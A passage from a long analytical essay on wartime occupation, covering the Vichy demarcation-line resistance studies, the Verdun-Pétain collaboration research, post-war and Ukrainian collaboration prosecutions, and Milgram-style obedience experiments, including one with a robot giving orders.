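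Their explanation was cooptation, or winning over potential opponents by giving them a share of power. Groups that the new regime gave authority had something to lose and were less likely to resist. Violent resistance was higher in regions dominated by groups that the regime had shut out. If this is right, devolution not only saves an occupier staff but also brings it the support of its intermediaries' followers. But the intermediaries' enemies also become the occupier's enemies, so the gain depends on which local faction it chooses.

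### What else changed at the line

Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro, who also co-wrote the article on French nationalism discussed earlier, studied the history of the line and found that the railways differed across it too. In *Lines of Demarcation* (2016), they argue that a natural experiment is only as sound as the historical research showing how places came to be on one side or the other.

Three days before the armistice talks began, Hitler met his generals Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl and set out seven guidelines for the terms. Only one dealt with the shape of the occupied zone, and it concerned transport. Jodl drew the boundary on a map so that two transport routes would lie inside the German zone. One ran across central France from Belfort, near the German frontier, through Le Creusot, Moulins and Bourges to Nantes, near the Atlantic. The other ran south from Tours through Bordeaux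 to Spain. Both followed double-track railways, which could carry trains in both directions at once and formed the main lines of the French network.

The line could therefore follow a plan even if it looked arbitrary to a farmer whose fields it divided. As evidence of how far it did, Kocher and Monteiro report in their appendix that communes within 20 kilometres of the line were on average 3.6 kilometres from the nearest double-track railway on the German side and 11.7 kilometres on the Vichy side.

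These railways were the Resistance's main target. At least two-thirds of the sabotage attacks in the study were on railways. Only 17 per cent of communes in the four departments had a double-track line, but 78 per cent of the sabotage took place in those communes. On a map, the attacks follow the main railways, and they are close to the demarcation line only where a main railway is.

This is the endogeneity problem again. Germany kept direct control of the places it most needed to guard, and its enemies attacked those places because they were important to Germany.

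### How railways alone can produce a zone effect

Kocher and Monteiro also reran their tests on Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage counts, adding only their own railway data. The table covers communes within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line. The numbers of communes with and without double track, and the last row, were calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| | German side | Vichy side |
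|---|---|---|
| Communes with double track | 53 | 18 |
| Sabotage events in each, on average | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Communes without double track | 106 | 131 |
| Sabotage events in each, on average | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Sabotage events per commune, all communes | 1.02 | 0.40 |

When similar communes are compared, the two sides are almost the same (2.81 and 2.61). If the zone had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 86 per cent of the time (p = 0.86). The overall averages differ so much because a third of the communes on the German side had a main railway, compared with an eighth on the Vichy side.

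To see how much the railways matter, suppose the form of rule made no difference, and German-side communes with and without double track had the same sabotage rates as their Vichy-side counterparts. The 53 with double track would have had about 138 sabotage events (53 × 2.61), and the other 106 about 10 (106 × 0.09). That makes 148 events, or 0.93 per commune, which is still more than twice the Vichy average.

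The German side actually had 162 events. If its communes had matched the overall Vichy average, they would have had 63. Of the 99 extra events, the railways therefore account for about 85, which leaves 14 for German rule, chance and everything else.

The data on fighting support the original finding even less. Kocher and Monteiro used their own counts to compare the two zones at four distances, separately for communes with and without double track. German-side communes had more fighting in only two of the eight comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Among communes without double track, the Vichy side had slightly more fighting at every distance.

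They also repeated the regression discontinuity analysis for both outcomes, at bandwidths from 5 to 25 kilometres, controlling for railways. The zone had no significant effect in 45 of 50 estimates. They used a 90 per cent confidence level, at which about five of 50 independent tests would look significant by chance. The 50 estimates are not independent, because they reuse much of the same data, but five significant results are still weak evidence for an effect.

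The original design was also weak near the line, where this kind of study should be strongest. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, leaving out the divided communes removed 89 per cent of the communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line. The study therefore had to estimate the difference in resistance at the line from communes further away, where railways, towns and roads were more likely to differ between the two sides.

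### The reply

Ferwerda and Miller answered an early version of the critique in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. They accepted that the railways were unevenly distributed, and their new data showed 2.5 to 4 times as much multiple-track railway on the German side as on the Vichy side. Kocher and Monteiro set out and dispute the paper's arguments in their appendix.

It maintained, however, that railways had not determined the line's exact route. German commanders had adjusted the boundary on the ground, and the two governments had negotiated further changes through the armistice commission. In Charente and Vienne, the Paris–Bordeaux railway lay about 20 kilometres from the line, too far to affect the tests with the narrowest bandwidths.

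These are fair points, but they do not fix the design. Small adjustments make the line locally random only if they changed which side the main railways were on about half the time, and the counts show they did not. Even if the railways had ended up on the German side by accident, they would still have attracted sabotage there. In Cher and Saône-et-Loire, which had more than three-quarters of the sabotage, the line ran close to a main railway.

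Ferwerda and Miller's main statistical argument in their reply was that sabotage remained higher on the German side after controlling for the total length of railway in each commune. They counted only attacks on railways and weighted each kilometre of multiple track twice as heavily as a kilometre of single track. They included single-track lines because the two kinds often met in the same commune, where nobody could tell which one the saboteurs had targeted.

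Kocher and Monteiro objected that the weighting was arbitrary because adding up the lengths of lines hides which railways mattered. A main line carrying troops to the Atlantic was far more important than two branch lines between small towns. They also pointed out that 14 of the 18 communes where the two kinds of line met were on the German side. When sabotage was measured per kilometre of multiple-track railway instead, in the reply, there was no significant difference between the zones at any bandwidth.

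The critics have the stronger argument, though their own controls are also incomplete. Main railways run through towns, beside main roads and past factories. The largest towns in Charente and Vienne were on the German side, and so was Le Creusot, whose munitions works Hitler expressly wanted to keep. Kocher and Monteiro acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of railways from these other differences. But they only had to show that the line was not close to random, and their evidence is enough for that.

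### The treatment changed midway

The comparison between the two zones is hard to interpret because the difference between them shrank partway through the period studied. German troops entered the southern zone in November 1942, and in early 1943 Germany stopped using the line as a barrier. Only 32 of the 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates took place before then. More than half of the events in the study came after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, when the Resistance was working with the Allies to stop German trains.

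Nearly all the sabotage therefore happened when German troops were on both sides of the line. At best, the study compares communes the Germans had occupied since 1940 with communes occupied since late 1942. Earlier experience could still have mattered, and the reply noted that in Saône-et-Loire the Resistance remained organised differently in the two former zones. But by then a group based on the Vichy side could walk a few kilometres and blow up a railway on the other. Ferwerda and Miller answered that saboteurs, wherever they come from, need help from people living near the target. That is reasonable, but the location of an attack is still only a rough guide to the attackers' politics.

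The best remaining support for the theory that native government reduced resistance comes from the period before the landings. In Kocher and Monteiro's counts for that period, communes with double-track railway within 10 kilometres of the line averaged 0.88 sabotage events on the German side and 0.38 on the Vichy side. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), and it almost disappears within 20 kilometres. Across all four departments, the Vichy side has slightly more sabotage.

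Vichy's officials worked on both sides of the line even before November 1942, but German supervision was closer on one side than on the other. A study of the line could therefore show whether an occupier should keep more of its own soldiers and officials near the people it rules, but not what would happen if the occupier dismissed the native administration altogether.

### What survives of the claim

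Neither side disputes that there was more sabotage on the German side of the line, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that Vichy's authority was the reason. The data are still too sparse to rule out an effect large enough to matter to an occupier. For communes with double track within 10 kilometres, the margin of error runs from about two fewer sabotage events on the German side to about two and a half more, compared with an average of fewer than three.

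Later work has not settled the question. Stommes and colleagues included Ferwerda and Miller's article in a review of 45 regression discontinuity studies from leading political science journals. About three times as many main results fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it, and most of the studies they could reanalyse had too little data to detect anything but large effects. They concluded that many such findings may be exaggerated. They drew no separate conclusion about the French study, so their review is a reason for caution but not a second refutation.

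Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, argues that readers can learn from a biased study if they have some idea of the size and direction of the bias. Here the railways clearly made the benefit of Vichy's rule look larger than it was, by enough to account for most of the gap in resistance. Someone who already thought that native government calms a population has little reason to give up that view because of this exchange, but should not count the original result as strong support for it.

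The second half of the cooptation argument, that the groups shut out of power did more of the fighting, has held up better. It depends less on where the line ran, and the critics' research also supports it. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes their project and reports a preliminary finding that both resistance and German repression varied with the local strength of the extreme left and right. However, left-wing areas were often industrial and had good railways, so resistance there could again reflect the available targets rather than politics.

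Italy had a similar boundary after Germany took over its north in 1943. Germany governed some border provinces directly, as "operational zones", and left the rest of the north to a Fascist government. Cannella, Makarin and Pique (2024), in *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation*, compared places near the boundary and found harsher persecution and more violence in the zones under direct German rule. After the war, people in those zones supported radical opposition parties more. The boundary divided regions with a shared history, which makes the comparison more credible, though it too depends on why the Germans drew the boundary where they did. The results suggest that direct rule was worse for the people who lived under it, but the study does not measure whether leaving the Fascists in charge made the occupation easier for Germany.

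## Who collaborated: intelligence files, trials and prosecutions

At the end of the Second World War, French military intelligence had a list of 95,314 people suspected of collaborating with the Germans. Economists have used it to study whether a trusted leader can make collaboration acceptable. Post-war courts in the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and France left even larger files. Since 2022, Ukraine has been prosecuting people who worked under Russian occupation, while much of the territory concerned is still occupied.

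### The French list

For *Heroes and Villains* (2020), Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues digitised the 2,106-page list of suspected collaborators. They attribute it to Colonel Paul Paillole, who had hunted German spies for Vichy before he joined the Free French. Some of the names came from the collaborators' own records. A raid in 1943 captured a membership file of the Parti populaire français (PPF), a fascist party. Paillole also obtained the papers of an official in Marcel Déat's Rassemblement national populaire (RNP) after the man was abducted in March 1944. The list's stated purpose was to name suspects for investigation, so a person's inclusion does not show that a court convicted them.

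| Group | Names on the list | Share of all names |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 17,968 | 19% |
| Milice | 15,404 | 16% |
| PPF | 9,403 | 10% |
| People working for the Gestapo | 5,274 | 6% |
| People working for German intelligence | 3,092 | 3% |
| Economic collaborators | 1,550 | 2% |

Most of the others belonged to smaller parties and armed groups, and about a fifth of the names have no type of collaboration listed. The list mainly records collaborationism rather than state collaboration. A town clerk who had only processed German demands would not normally appear under any of these headings.

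### Verdun and the 7 per cent

People who admired Pétain in 1940 may already have held authoritarian views, so a correlation between admiring him and collaborating would be weak evidence that one caused the other. Cagé and colleagues therefore studied people whom chance had connected to him during the First World War.

In 1914 most French infantry regiments recruited from a particular district. Germany attacked the fortress town of Verdun in February 1916, and the army put Pétain in command five days later, largely because he was available. He had regiments fight for a few days at a time and then rest away from the front. The commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, chose which regiments to send based on the needs of the moment. By 1 May, when the army promoted Pétain away from the battle, 92 of the 173 line regiments had served there under him. Others fought at Verdun later under different generals.

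The home municipalities of those 92 regiments had until then resembled the rest of France. They voted much like their neighbours in 1914 and lost a similar share of their people over the whole war. By 1945 they had about 7 per cent more listed collaborators per inhabitant than otherwise similar municipalities in the same department (margin of error roughly 3 to 11 per cent). The difference is 7 to 9 per cent in the published version, by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023).

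Municipalities whose regiments fought at Verdun only after Pétain had left show no such difference. Nor do those whose men had served under him earlier but not at Verdun, or under Ferdinand Foch, the other great French commander of the war, who died in 1929. Cagé and colleagues therefore argue that neither the battle nor the general was enough on its own. The veterans and Pétain shared a reputation for having saved France. People trusted them to put the country first, so when Pétain endorsed collaboration, the veterans at home made his position respectable. Their own standing rested partly on his, so they also stood to lose if he came to be seen as a traitor.

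Joseph Darnand is the most extreme example. He served at Verdun under Pétain, who later decorated him, and he fought the Germans again in 1940. As late as 1943 he approached the Resistance. He led the Milice and ended the war in an SS uniform. Two days before his execution, he wrote to de Gaulle that his men's only mistake was "to have been faithful to a great soldier".

### Testing money, trauma and values

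Cagé and colleagues found similar increases in the veterans' communities for membership of collaborationist parties, paramilitary groups and German organisations, and for business dealings. If these communities had collaborated because they expected favours from Pétain's government, the increase should have been largest for economic collaboration. If the horror of the battle had made men violent, it should have been largest for paramilitary groups. Women and people born after 1914 also collaborated more, although they had not fought at Verdun.

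They also followed 13,297 listed people who had moved away from their place of birth. Among those living in the same town, people born in a municipality linked to Pétain through Verdun were over-represented, which suggests that they had brought attitudes with them and were not only copying their new neighbours. The neighbours mattered too, because migrants from other places were also more likely to be listed if they had settled in a municipality with that link.

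The effect on resistance was mixed. In separate records of about 426,000 recognised resisters, the same municipalities produced 8 per cent fewer of the civilian fighters who joined late in the war. But they produced more members of the intelligence and escape networks that helped the Allies early on, and more of the soldiers who followed de Gaulle, who had himself served under Pétain at Verdun. Service at Verdun may therefore have made people more willing to act for a cause in addition to making them more willing to accept Pétain's.

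### Doubts about the study

French historians attacked the study before its publication. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out their objections in *Heroes and villains* (2024) and adds some of his own. The historians argued that by 1916 the army had moved so many men between regiments that a regiment no longer represented its home district. They examined infantrymen of the 1914 class who had enlisted through the Châteauroux office and died by the end of 1916. Only a tenth were in the town's own regiment when they died.

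Cagé and colleagues replied that such mixing dilutes the effect, so the true effect must be larger than 7 per cent. Gelman points out that this is correct on average if the mixing was unrelated to later politics. But dilution also makes an effect harder to distinguish from other differences between regions. The municipalities linked to Pétain form large geographic blocks. The study allows for this by grouping municipalities by regiment when it calculates its margins of error, but with so few blocks, an unrelated regional difference could still look like an effect of Verdun.

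The historians also doubted the list, writing that nobody knew who had compiled it, that it had never been in a public archive, and that Paillole had left his post before the end of 1944. They estimated that the PPF had 40,000 to 50,000 members, so the 9,403 on the list are about a fifth of them. The average municipality has only 2.42 names. Gelman therefore suggests that the study may have measured who got onto the list rather than who collaborated.

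That could explain the result only if the list were more complete in the municipalities linked to Pétain than in others nearby. This is possible, since captured party files covered some places better than others, but it would not explain the elections. The same municipalities voted less for the left as early as 1919, and in the first round in 1936 their vote for the right was 7.7 per cent higher. The election results are open to the same doubts about regiments and regions, but not to the doubts about the list. They are better evidence than the list that Pétain's reputation changed opinion, and the change appears in them well before the occupation.

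### What a trusted leader changed

If the study is right, an occupier has a reason to keep a respected native leader in place apart from his command of ministries, because he can make cooperation acceptable to people who receive no orders from him. An occupier could not easily create a leader like Pétain, who had earned his reputation 24 years earlier by fighting the same enemy.

However, about 100 of every 107 listed collaborators in the municipalities linked to Pétain would have collaborated without that link. Everyone in France heard his broadcasts, so comparing these municipalities with others cannot show how much he changed opinion in the country as a whole.

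A difference between municipalities also does not show why any one person collaborated. A young man from one of these municipalities may have joined the Milice because he admired his father's commander, because his friends had joined, or to avoid labour in Germany. The largest group on the list belonged to Déat's party, which attacked Pétain's government for not going far enough, so loyalty to Pétain can hardly have been their only reason. His prestige may instead have made authoritarian politics more acceptable, including movements he did not lead.

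### The post-war courts

After the liberation, the courts examined far more people than the intelligence list had named. The table's imprisonment rates come from Peter Novick's *The Resistance versus Vichy* (1968), and the other figures are approximate national totals. Some countries counted people under investigation and others counted files.

| Country | Investigated | Convicted or penalised | Imprisoned per 100,000 inhabitants | Executed after trial |
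|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 93,000 | 46,000 | 633 | 25 |
| Belgium | 405,000 | 53,000 | 596 | 242 |
| Netherlands | 425,000 | 65,000 | 419 | 40 |
| France | 300,000 | 95,000 | 94 | 790 |

These figures do not show which countries' people collaborated most. France imprisoned the smallest share of its population, although it had a collaborating government. About half of its penalties were "national degradation", which took away the right to vote and hold public office. French people also killed some 9,000 suspected collaborators without a proper trial, most of them before or during the liberation.

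Norway penalised about half the people it investigated, compared with about one in seven in Belgium and the Netherlands. Its government in exile had made membership of Nasjonal Samling, Quisling's party, an offence in itself, so prosecutors needed little more evidence than the membership register. Many members accepted a fine without a trial. In the Netherlands, too, many of the lesser cases concerned membership of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party.

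The party registers give some clues to motive. The NSB grew from about 30,000 members before the invasion to about 100,000 at its peak, and the Dutch called the newcomers *meikevers*, or May bugs, after the month of the German invasion. Nasjonal Samling won about 2 per cent of the vote in 1936 but had more than 40,000 members by late 1943. Most members of both parties therefore joined under German rule. Some may have converted sincerely, but the timing also fits people who expected Germany to win or wanted a job the party controlled.

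In Norway, about two in five policemen joined Quisling's party, many under pressure from their superiors in the autumn of 1940, compared with fewer than one in fifty Norwegians overall. Support for Quisling is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since his party could end a policeman's career.

### Whom the courts missed

Courts could punish a party member on documentary evidence, but an official who had kept processing paperwork could show that his orders came from a lawful superior. He could often find a resister to testify for him. Knut Rød, the police inspector who organised the arrests of Jews in Oslo in 1942, had been a party member, but courts acquitted him twice, in 1946 and 1948, accepting that he had secretly helped the Resistance. He returned to the police and served until 1965.

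René Bousquet, whose men had carried out the Paris round-up, was sentenced to five years of national degradation in 1949. The court lifted the sentence at once because of his services to the Resistance, and he later had a career in banking. Maurice Papon had helped to organise deportations as a senior official of the Bordeaux prefecture. He later became head of the Paris police and a government minister, and was not convicted until 1998. Lawyers had planned to use Paillole's list as evidence at Papon's trial, but Cagé and colleagues report that it disappeared again, perhaps because some of his accusers were on it.

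Employers could also punish officials by dismissing them. According to Judt's *Postwar*, 17,500 Dutch civil servants lost their jobs, while hardly anyone in business, education or the professions did. Dismissals seldom produced files as detailed as those from a trial, so historians know less about the people dismissed.

This selection makes the trial records a poor guide to the social profile of collaborators as a whole. They over-represent people who joined an organization, wore a uniform or signed a letter of denunciation. The occupation depended at least as much on policemen and clerks who belonged to no party as it did on fascists, but a historian who took the records as a fair sample would conclude that fascists did most of the collaborating.

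The totals also don't show what share of people acted for money, belief or a private grudge, because the courts classified cases by offence. Defendants gave reasons, but chose ones that might reduce their sentences. A committed Nazi was better off saying he had needed the wages, and an official saying he had protected the public. Letters denouncing neighbours are more revealing because their writers were not yet defending themselves, but a writer could still present a quarrel over a fence or an inheritance as loyalty to the new order.

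### Mayors in Russian-occupied Ukraine

Russia seized large parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in February and March 2022, and its soldiers looked for whoever was in charge of each town. Voters had elected the mayors and councils in 2020, and Socor's *In Southern Ukraine, Russian Occupation Policy Takes Shape (Part Three)* described them that spring as loyal to Ukraine. They faced much the same choice as Dutch officials had in 1940. According to openDemocracy's *Ukraine's occupied towns are facing a tough choice*, a mayor who stayed at work might seem to recognise the occupation, but one who left might see the town collapse.

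*Become mayor or we will break your legs* (Petruniok, 2025) describes how many local officials tried to avoid dealing with the Russians, organising evacuations, food and medicine mostly without contact with the occupation forces. Reforms before the war had given these officials more power and made them well known, so a working town hall under a Ukrainian mayor was itself an obstacle to Russian control.

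Petruniok, who works for the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, analysed 133 cases of persecution of local officials, 65 of them in the city and region of Kherson. Most of the detentions took place in March and April 2022. More than half of the victims were mayors, community heads, their deputies or former holders of such posts, and ZMINA recorded violence in 47 cases. Russian soldiers often did not know what powers an official had. They wanted the person others would follow, who was sometimes a former mayor. The Kyiv Independent reports that they also targeted officials' relatives, and that Russia's security service, the FSB, oversaw the detentions in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions.

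Nobody has counted how many mayors, councillors, policemen and teachers agreed to serve. After Russian forces abducted Melitopol's mayor, Ivan Fedorov, city council member Halyna Danylchenko took his place. Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson, headed the occupation administration in the Kherson region. The Kherson news outlet MOST writes that some of the officials elected there in 2020 betrayed Ukraine, while others tried "to sit on two chairs". Petruniok left out officials under investigation for treason or collaboration, so his cases cannot show what share of officials refused. They do show that Russia wanted to govern through existing officials and used torture when officials refused.

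### Bringing in officials from Russia

Petruniok found that the occupation administrations worked badly in the first months because Russia had too few loyal and competent people. It appointed inexperienced people and replaced them often, which made residents trust them even less.

Russia then drew on territory it already held. According to Eurozine's *Terror, collaboration and resistance*, officials from Crimea helped organise the 2022 annexation referendums in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, and officials from the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics did the same in their own regions. The occupiers sent teachers to Crimea for training in Russian language and history. Some senior officials came from Russia itself. Sergei Yeliseyev, a former FSB officer who had served in Kaliningrad's government, took over the Kherson region's administration in July 2022.

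The researcher Serhii Danylov estimates that Russia expected to consolidate control of the two southern regions in nine months but needed three and a half years. In an interview summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Children informing on parents, teachers beaten, collaborators later jailed*, he says Russia needed systematic violence, child informers and eventually people brought in from Russia. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the staff shortage Petruniok describes.

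Russia had more difficulty recruiting local officials in Ukraine than Germany had in Denmark, because it wanted to annex the territory and so was asking mayors to help abolish the state that had given them their authority. It has also made it hard for other residents to refuse to cooperate. SCEEUS's *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine* reports that residents without a Russian passport face deportation and the loss of healthcare, property and work. Friedrich's *They Came to 'Liberate' Us and Left Us with Nothing* (2024) concludes that the longer an occupation lasts, the harder it becomes for people to avoid acts that could count as collaboration.

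### Ukraine's collaboration law

In March 2022 Ukraine added Article 111-1, "Collaborative activity", to its criminal code, mainly to deter people from working with the Russians. By the end of 2025 its security service had investigated 8,780 cases. The table uses the breakdown in *Four years of "prevention"* (Deputat, Syniuk and Demura, 2026), with simplified legal categories.

| Conduct | Cases | Share |
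|---|---|---|
| Managerial posts in occupation bodies | 3,956 | 45% |
| Posts in police or courts, or service in armed groups | 2,174 | 25% |
| Business with the occupier or material support | 913 | 10% |
| Promoting Russian policy in education | 601 | 7% |
| Public statements | 450 | 5% |
| Political events and information work | 391 | 4% |
| Non-managerial posts in occupation bodies | 287 | 3% |
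| Acts that caused deaths or other grave harm | 8 | 0.1% |

Other counts differ because they include different stages of a case. An earlier report by ZMINA (2025) gives 9,179 registered proceedings by June 2024. Deputat and colleagues report that new cases fell from 3,207 in 2023 to 2,420 in 2024 and 1,714 in 2025, with the steepest drop in minor offences. In 2025 prosecutors named suspects in 719 cases and sent 523 to court.

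The largest age group among the suspects is 40 to 54, most have higher or vocational education, and very few have a criminal record, which is not the profile the French list would suggest. These are the kind of people who can run an office, and nearly half the cases concern managerial posts. Most suspects had no job or place in education on record. That could mean that poverty drove them to work for Russia, or that Ukrainian authorities had no current information about people living under occupation.

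Courts had issued 3,103 judgments by the end of 2025, and only 11 were acquittals. More than 80 per cent of the 2025 judgments on education, managerial posts and police work came from trials without the accused present. In such a trial, the judge cannot ask a school director whether she took the post for the salary, out of sympathy for Russia or because soldiers had threatened her son.

The law punishes only people who take a post voluntarily, but Deputat and colleagues found that courts increasingly treated staying in occupied territory as evidence of free choice. The Supreme Court has since tightened the requirements for checking whether the choice was free, in April 2026 rulings described in SUD.UA's *The Supreme Court Shapes Practice During the War* (2026).

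### Firefighters and the United Nations

Ukrainian courts have also convicted people who worked in fire and rescue units. Doctors and municipal workers face prosecution mostly if they held managerial posts. ZMINA points out that the law has no exceptions for medical staff, emergency responders or people who keep the heating and water running. Human Rights Watch found that public employees could hardly avoid breaking the law if they stayed in their jobs after Russia occupied their towns.

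The UN's human rights monitors have repeatedly warned that Ukraine prosecutes people for work that an occupier may lawfully require. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets an occupying power compel adults to work for public utilities and health services, among other things. A separate UN commission of inquiry objected that Ukrainian law defines collaboration so broadly that it criminalizes acts that do not harm national security. Deputat and colleagues report both criticisms and agree with them.

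Ukraine has a serious reason for a broad law. One that punished only party activists would miss much of what keeps an occupation going, as the courts did after 1945. But firefighters protect the same residents whoever governs them. Danylov warns that the law may also make it harder to reintegrate these regions. An official who expects prison if Ukraine returns has a reason to hope it doesn't, so a punishment meant to deter collaboration can bind those who have already collaborated more closely to Russia.

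### Motives in the three sets of records

Political belief is easiest to see in the French list and the post-war trials, because both relied heavily on membership of fascist organisations, though many members joined only once Germany was in control. The Ukrainian categories are based more on the posts people held than on their opinions, and only a small share of cases concern public statements or political work.

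The categories don't show how many people collaborated for money. Only 2 per cent of the French names are listed as economic collaborators, but a man who worked for the Gestapo may have done it for the pay, as most of the German agents in Kitson's study did. Business dealings make up a tenth of the Ukrainian cases, but the managers and policemen in the other categories also drew salaries.

Fear is prominent in the evidence from Ukraine partly because ZMINA interviewed people who had suffered for refusing. Paillole's list had no column for threats, and post-war judges had good reason to distrust defendants who said they had acted under threat. The evidence therefore does not show that Russia's intermediaries were more afraid than Germany's. Private grievance is even harder to measure, because it appears mainly in denunciations and few people gave it as their reason.

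## Experiments on obeying people and machines

A policeman who says after a war that he only followed orders may be trying to avoid blame. Psychologists can avoid relying on such accounts by giving orders themselves and watching who obeys. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested 780 people this way in 1961 and 1962, with a scientist giving the orders. Later researchers have used a robot or a chatbot instead.

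### Milgram's numbers

Milgram told his participants that they were helping with a study of memory. Each participant played a "teacher", who tested a "learner" on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, but the teacher could hear him screaming from the next room. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, starting with "please continue" and ending with "you have no other choice, you must go on". In the baseline version, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had expected about one in a thousand to do so.

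Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. The table shows some of them, with figures that Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked against his original data sheets.

| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
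| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers (actors) refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher reads the questions, and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Experimenter leaves, with a telephone number | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 | 3% |

The assisting role in Milgram's experiments is the closest to office work under an occupation. A registrar who listed the Jews of a Dutch town never had to arrest anyone, and almost all of Milgram's participants were willing to do a job at that distance from the harm. Participants were less willing to continue when their colleagues refused, which fits the way Norway's teachers resisted together.

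The last two rows fit the history less well. Obedience fell sharply once the experimenter left the room, yet Dutch and French officials kept working with very few Germans nearby, so something other than being watched must have made them continue. Only one person in 40 went to the maximum without being told to, so obedience cannot explain why Vichy passed anti-Jewish laws that Germany had not ordered.

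Even a short acquaintance with the victim may make people more reluctant to obey. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) had half of their 80 participants teach the learner for about eight minutes before testing him. These participants needed more urging to continue. The experiment stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 78 per cent of them reached that point, compared with 90 per cent of the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

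The differences between Milgram's versions are more trustworthy than the famous baseline figure. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes how Milgram adjusted his procedure until most people obeyed, then edited his film of the experiment to play down resistance. Across the 21 versions that can be compared, 44 per cent of participants obeyed. Many participants may also have suspected a trick. According to the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions and found that most people doubted the learner was seriously harmed.

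### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people in his laboratory entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt fully responsible for what they did. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people do terrible things for an authority when they identify with it and believe in its cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science. They call this engaged followership.

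Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's fourth phrase, the only one of the four that is plainly an order. If people were surrendering their will, the order should have worked best, but participants nearly always refused to go on after hearing it. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character and did not know what was coming. Ten heard the fourth phrase, and nine of those stopped at once.

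Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram. They point out that their own participants are told they can leave whenever they like, so telling them "you have no other choice" breaks a promise as well as giving an order. They think the same happened at Yale. A polite request from a professor can also feel like a command. They cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test rather than a noble cause.

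Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) found in two studies that people went further with an unpleasant online task when they thought it served neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not find this. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026) used real, mildly painful shocks and found that participants who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not.

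Milgram's own recordings and survey are hard for both theories to explain. In the 140 sessions described in the Open University's *‘Please continue’*, the words "please continue" almost always kept people going, while arguments for continuing tended to make them leave. If people obeyed because they believed in the research, at least some of the arguments should have persuaded them. Milgram's theory has trouble with the survey he took afterwards, in which obedient participants blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, though they may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

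A simpler explanation is that people dread confrontation. In versions where participants could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of 11 per cent went to the end, compared with 55 per cent where stopping required open defiance. Grzyb and Dolinski, who report these figures, think participants were torn because they wanted neither to hurt the learner nor to disappoint the experimenter.

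For senior officials, the historical record fits Haslam and Reicher's account better than Milgram's. René Bousquet bargained over who would arrest whom, Laval offered children the Germans had not yet asked for, and Dutch civil servants used the occupation to enact plans of their own. All of them were still exercising judgement. But the cause they shared with Germany was often narrow, such as a common enemy or a reform that parliament had blocked, and many felt more loyalty to Pétain or to their own ministry than to the occupier. *Shock Treatment* also cites research showing that Adolf Eichmann and other Nazi functionaries acted with conviction and initiative, but they belonged to the occupier's own movement, so we can infer little from their zeal about the officials of an occupied country.

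Fear of confrontation probably explains the clerks' obedience better than either theory does. Nobody asked them whether they agreed with the policy, and refusing would have meant confronting a superior they had known for years. All three explanations leave out salaries and the threat of prison.

### Passing an order on

In most of these experiments the participant carries out the orders, but an intermediary usually passes them on to someone else. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), an experimenter gave orders to participants, who relayed them to a person or a robot that delivered real shocks. On average, participants passed on about 25 of 30 orders to give a shock. Twelve of the 40 participants disobeyed at least once.

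People seem much more likely to refuse an order when they know they are allowed to. Only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in the earlier studies that *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reviews. The military officer cadets in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* were told explicitly that they did not have to follow instructions, and 62 per cent of them refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, although each shock earned them five cents. The two groups differed in other ways, so the permission may not explain the whole gap, though one might expect officer cadets to be unusually obedient.

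### Robots and chatbots giving the orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński repeated the shortened experiment with 20 people taking orders from a professor and 20 from a robot (*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, 2023). In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts (Science in Poland, *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

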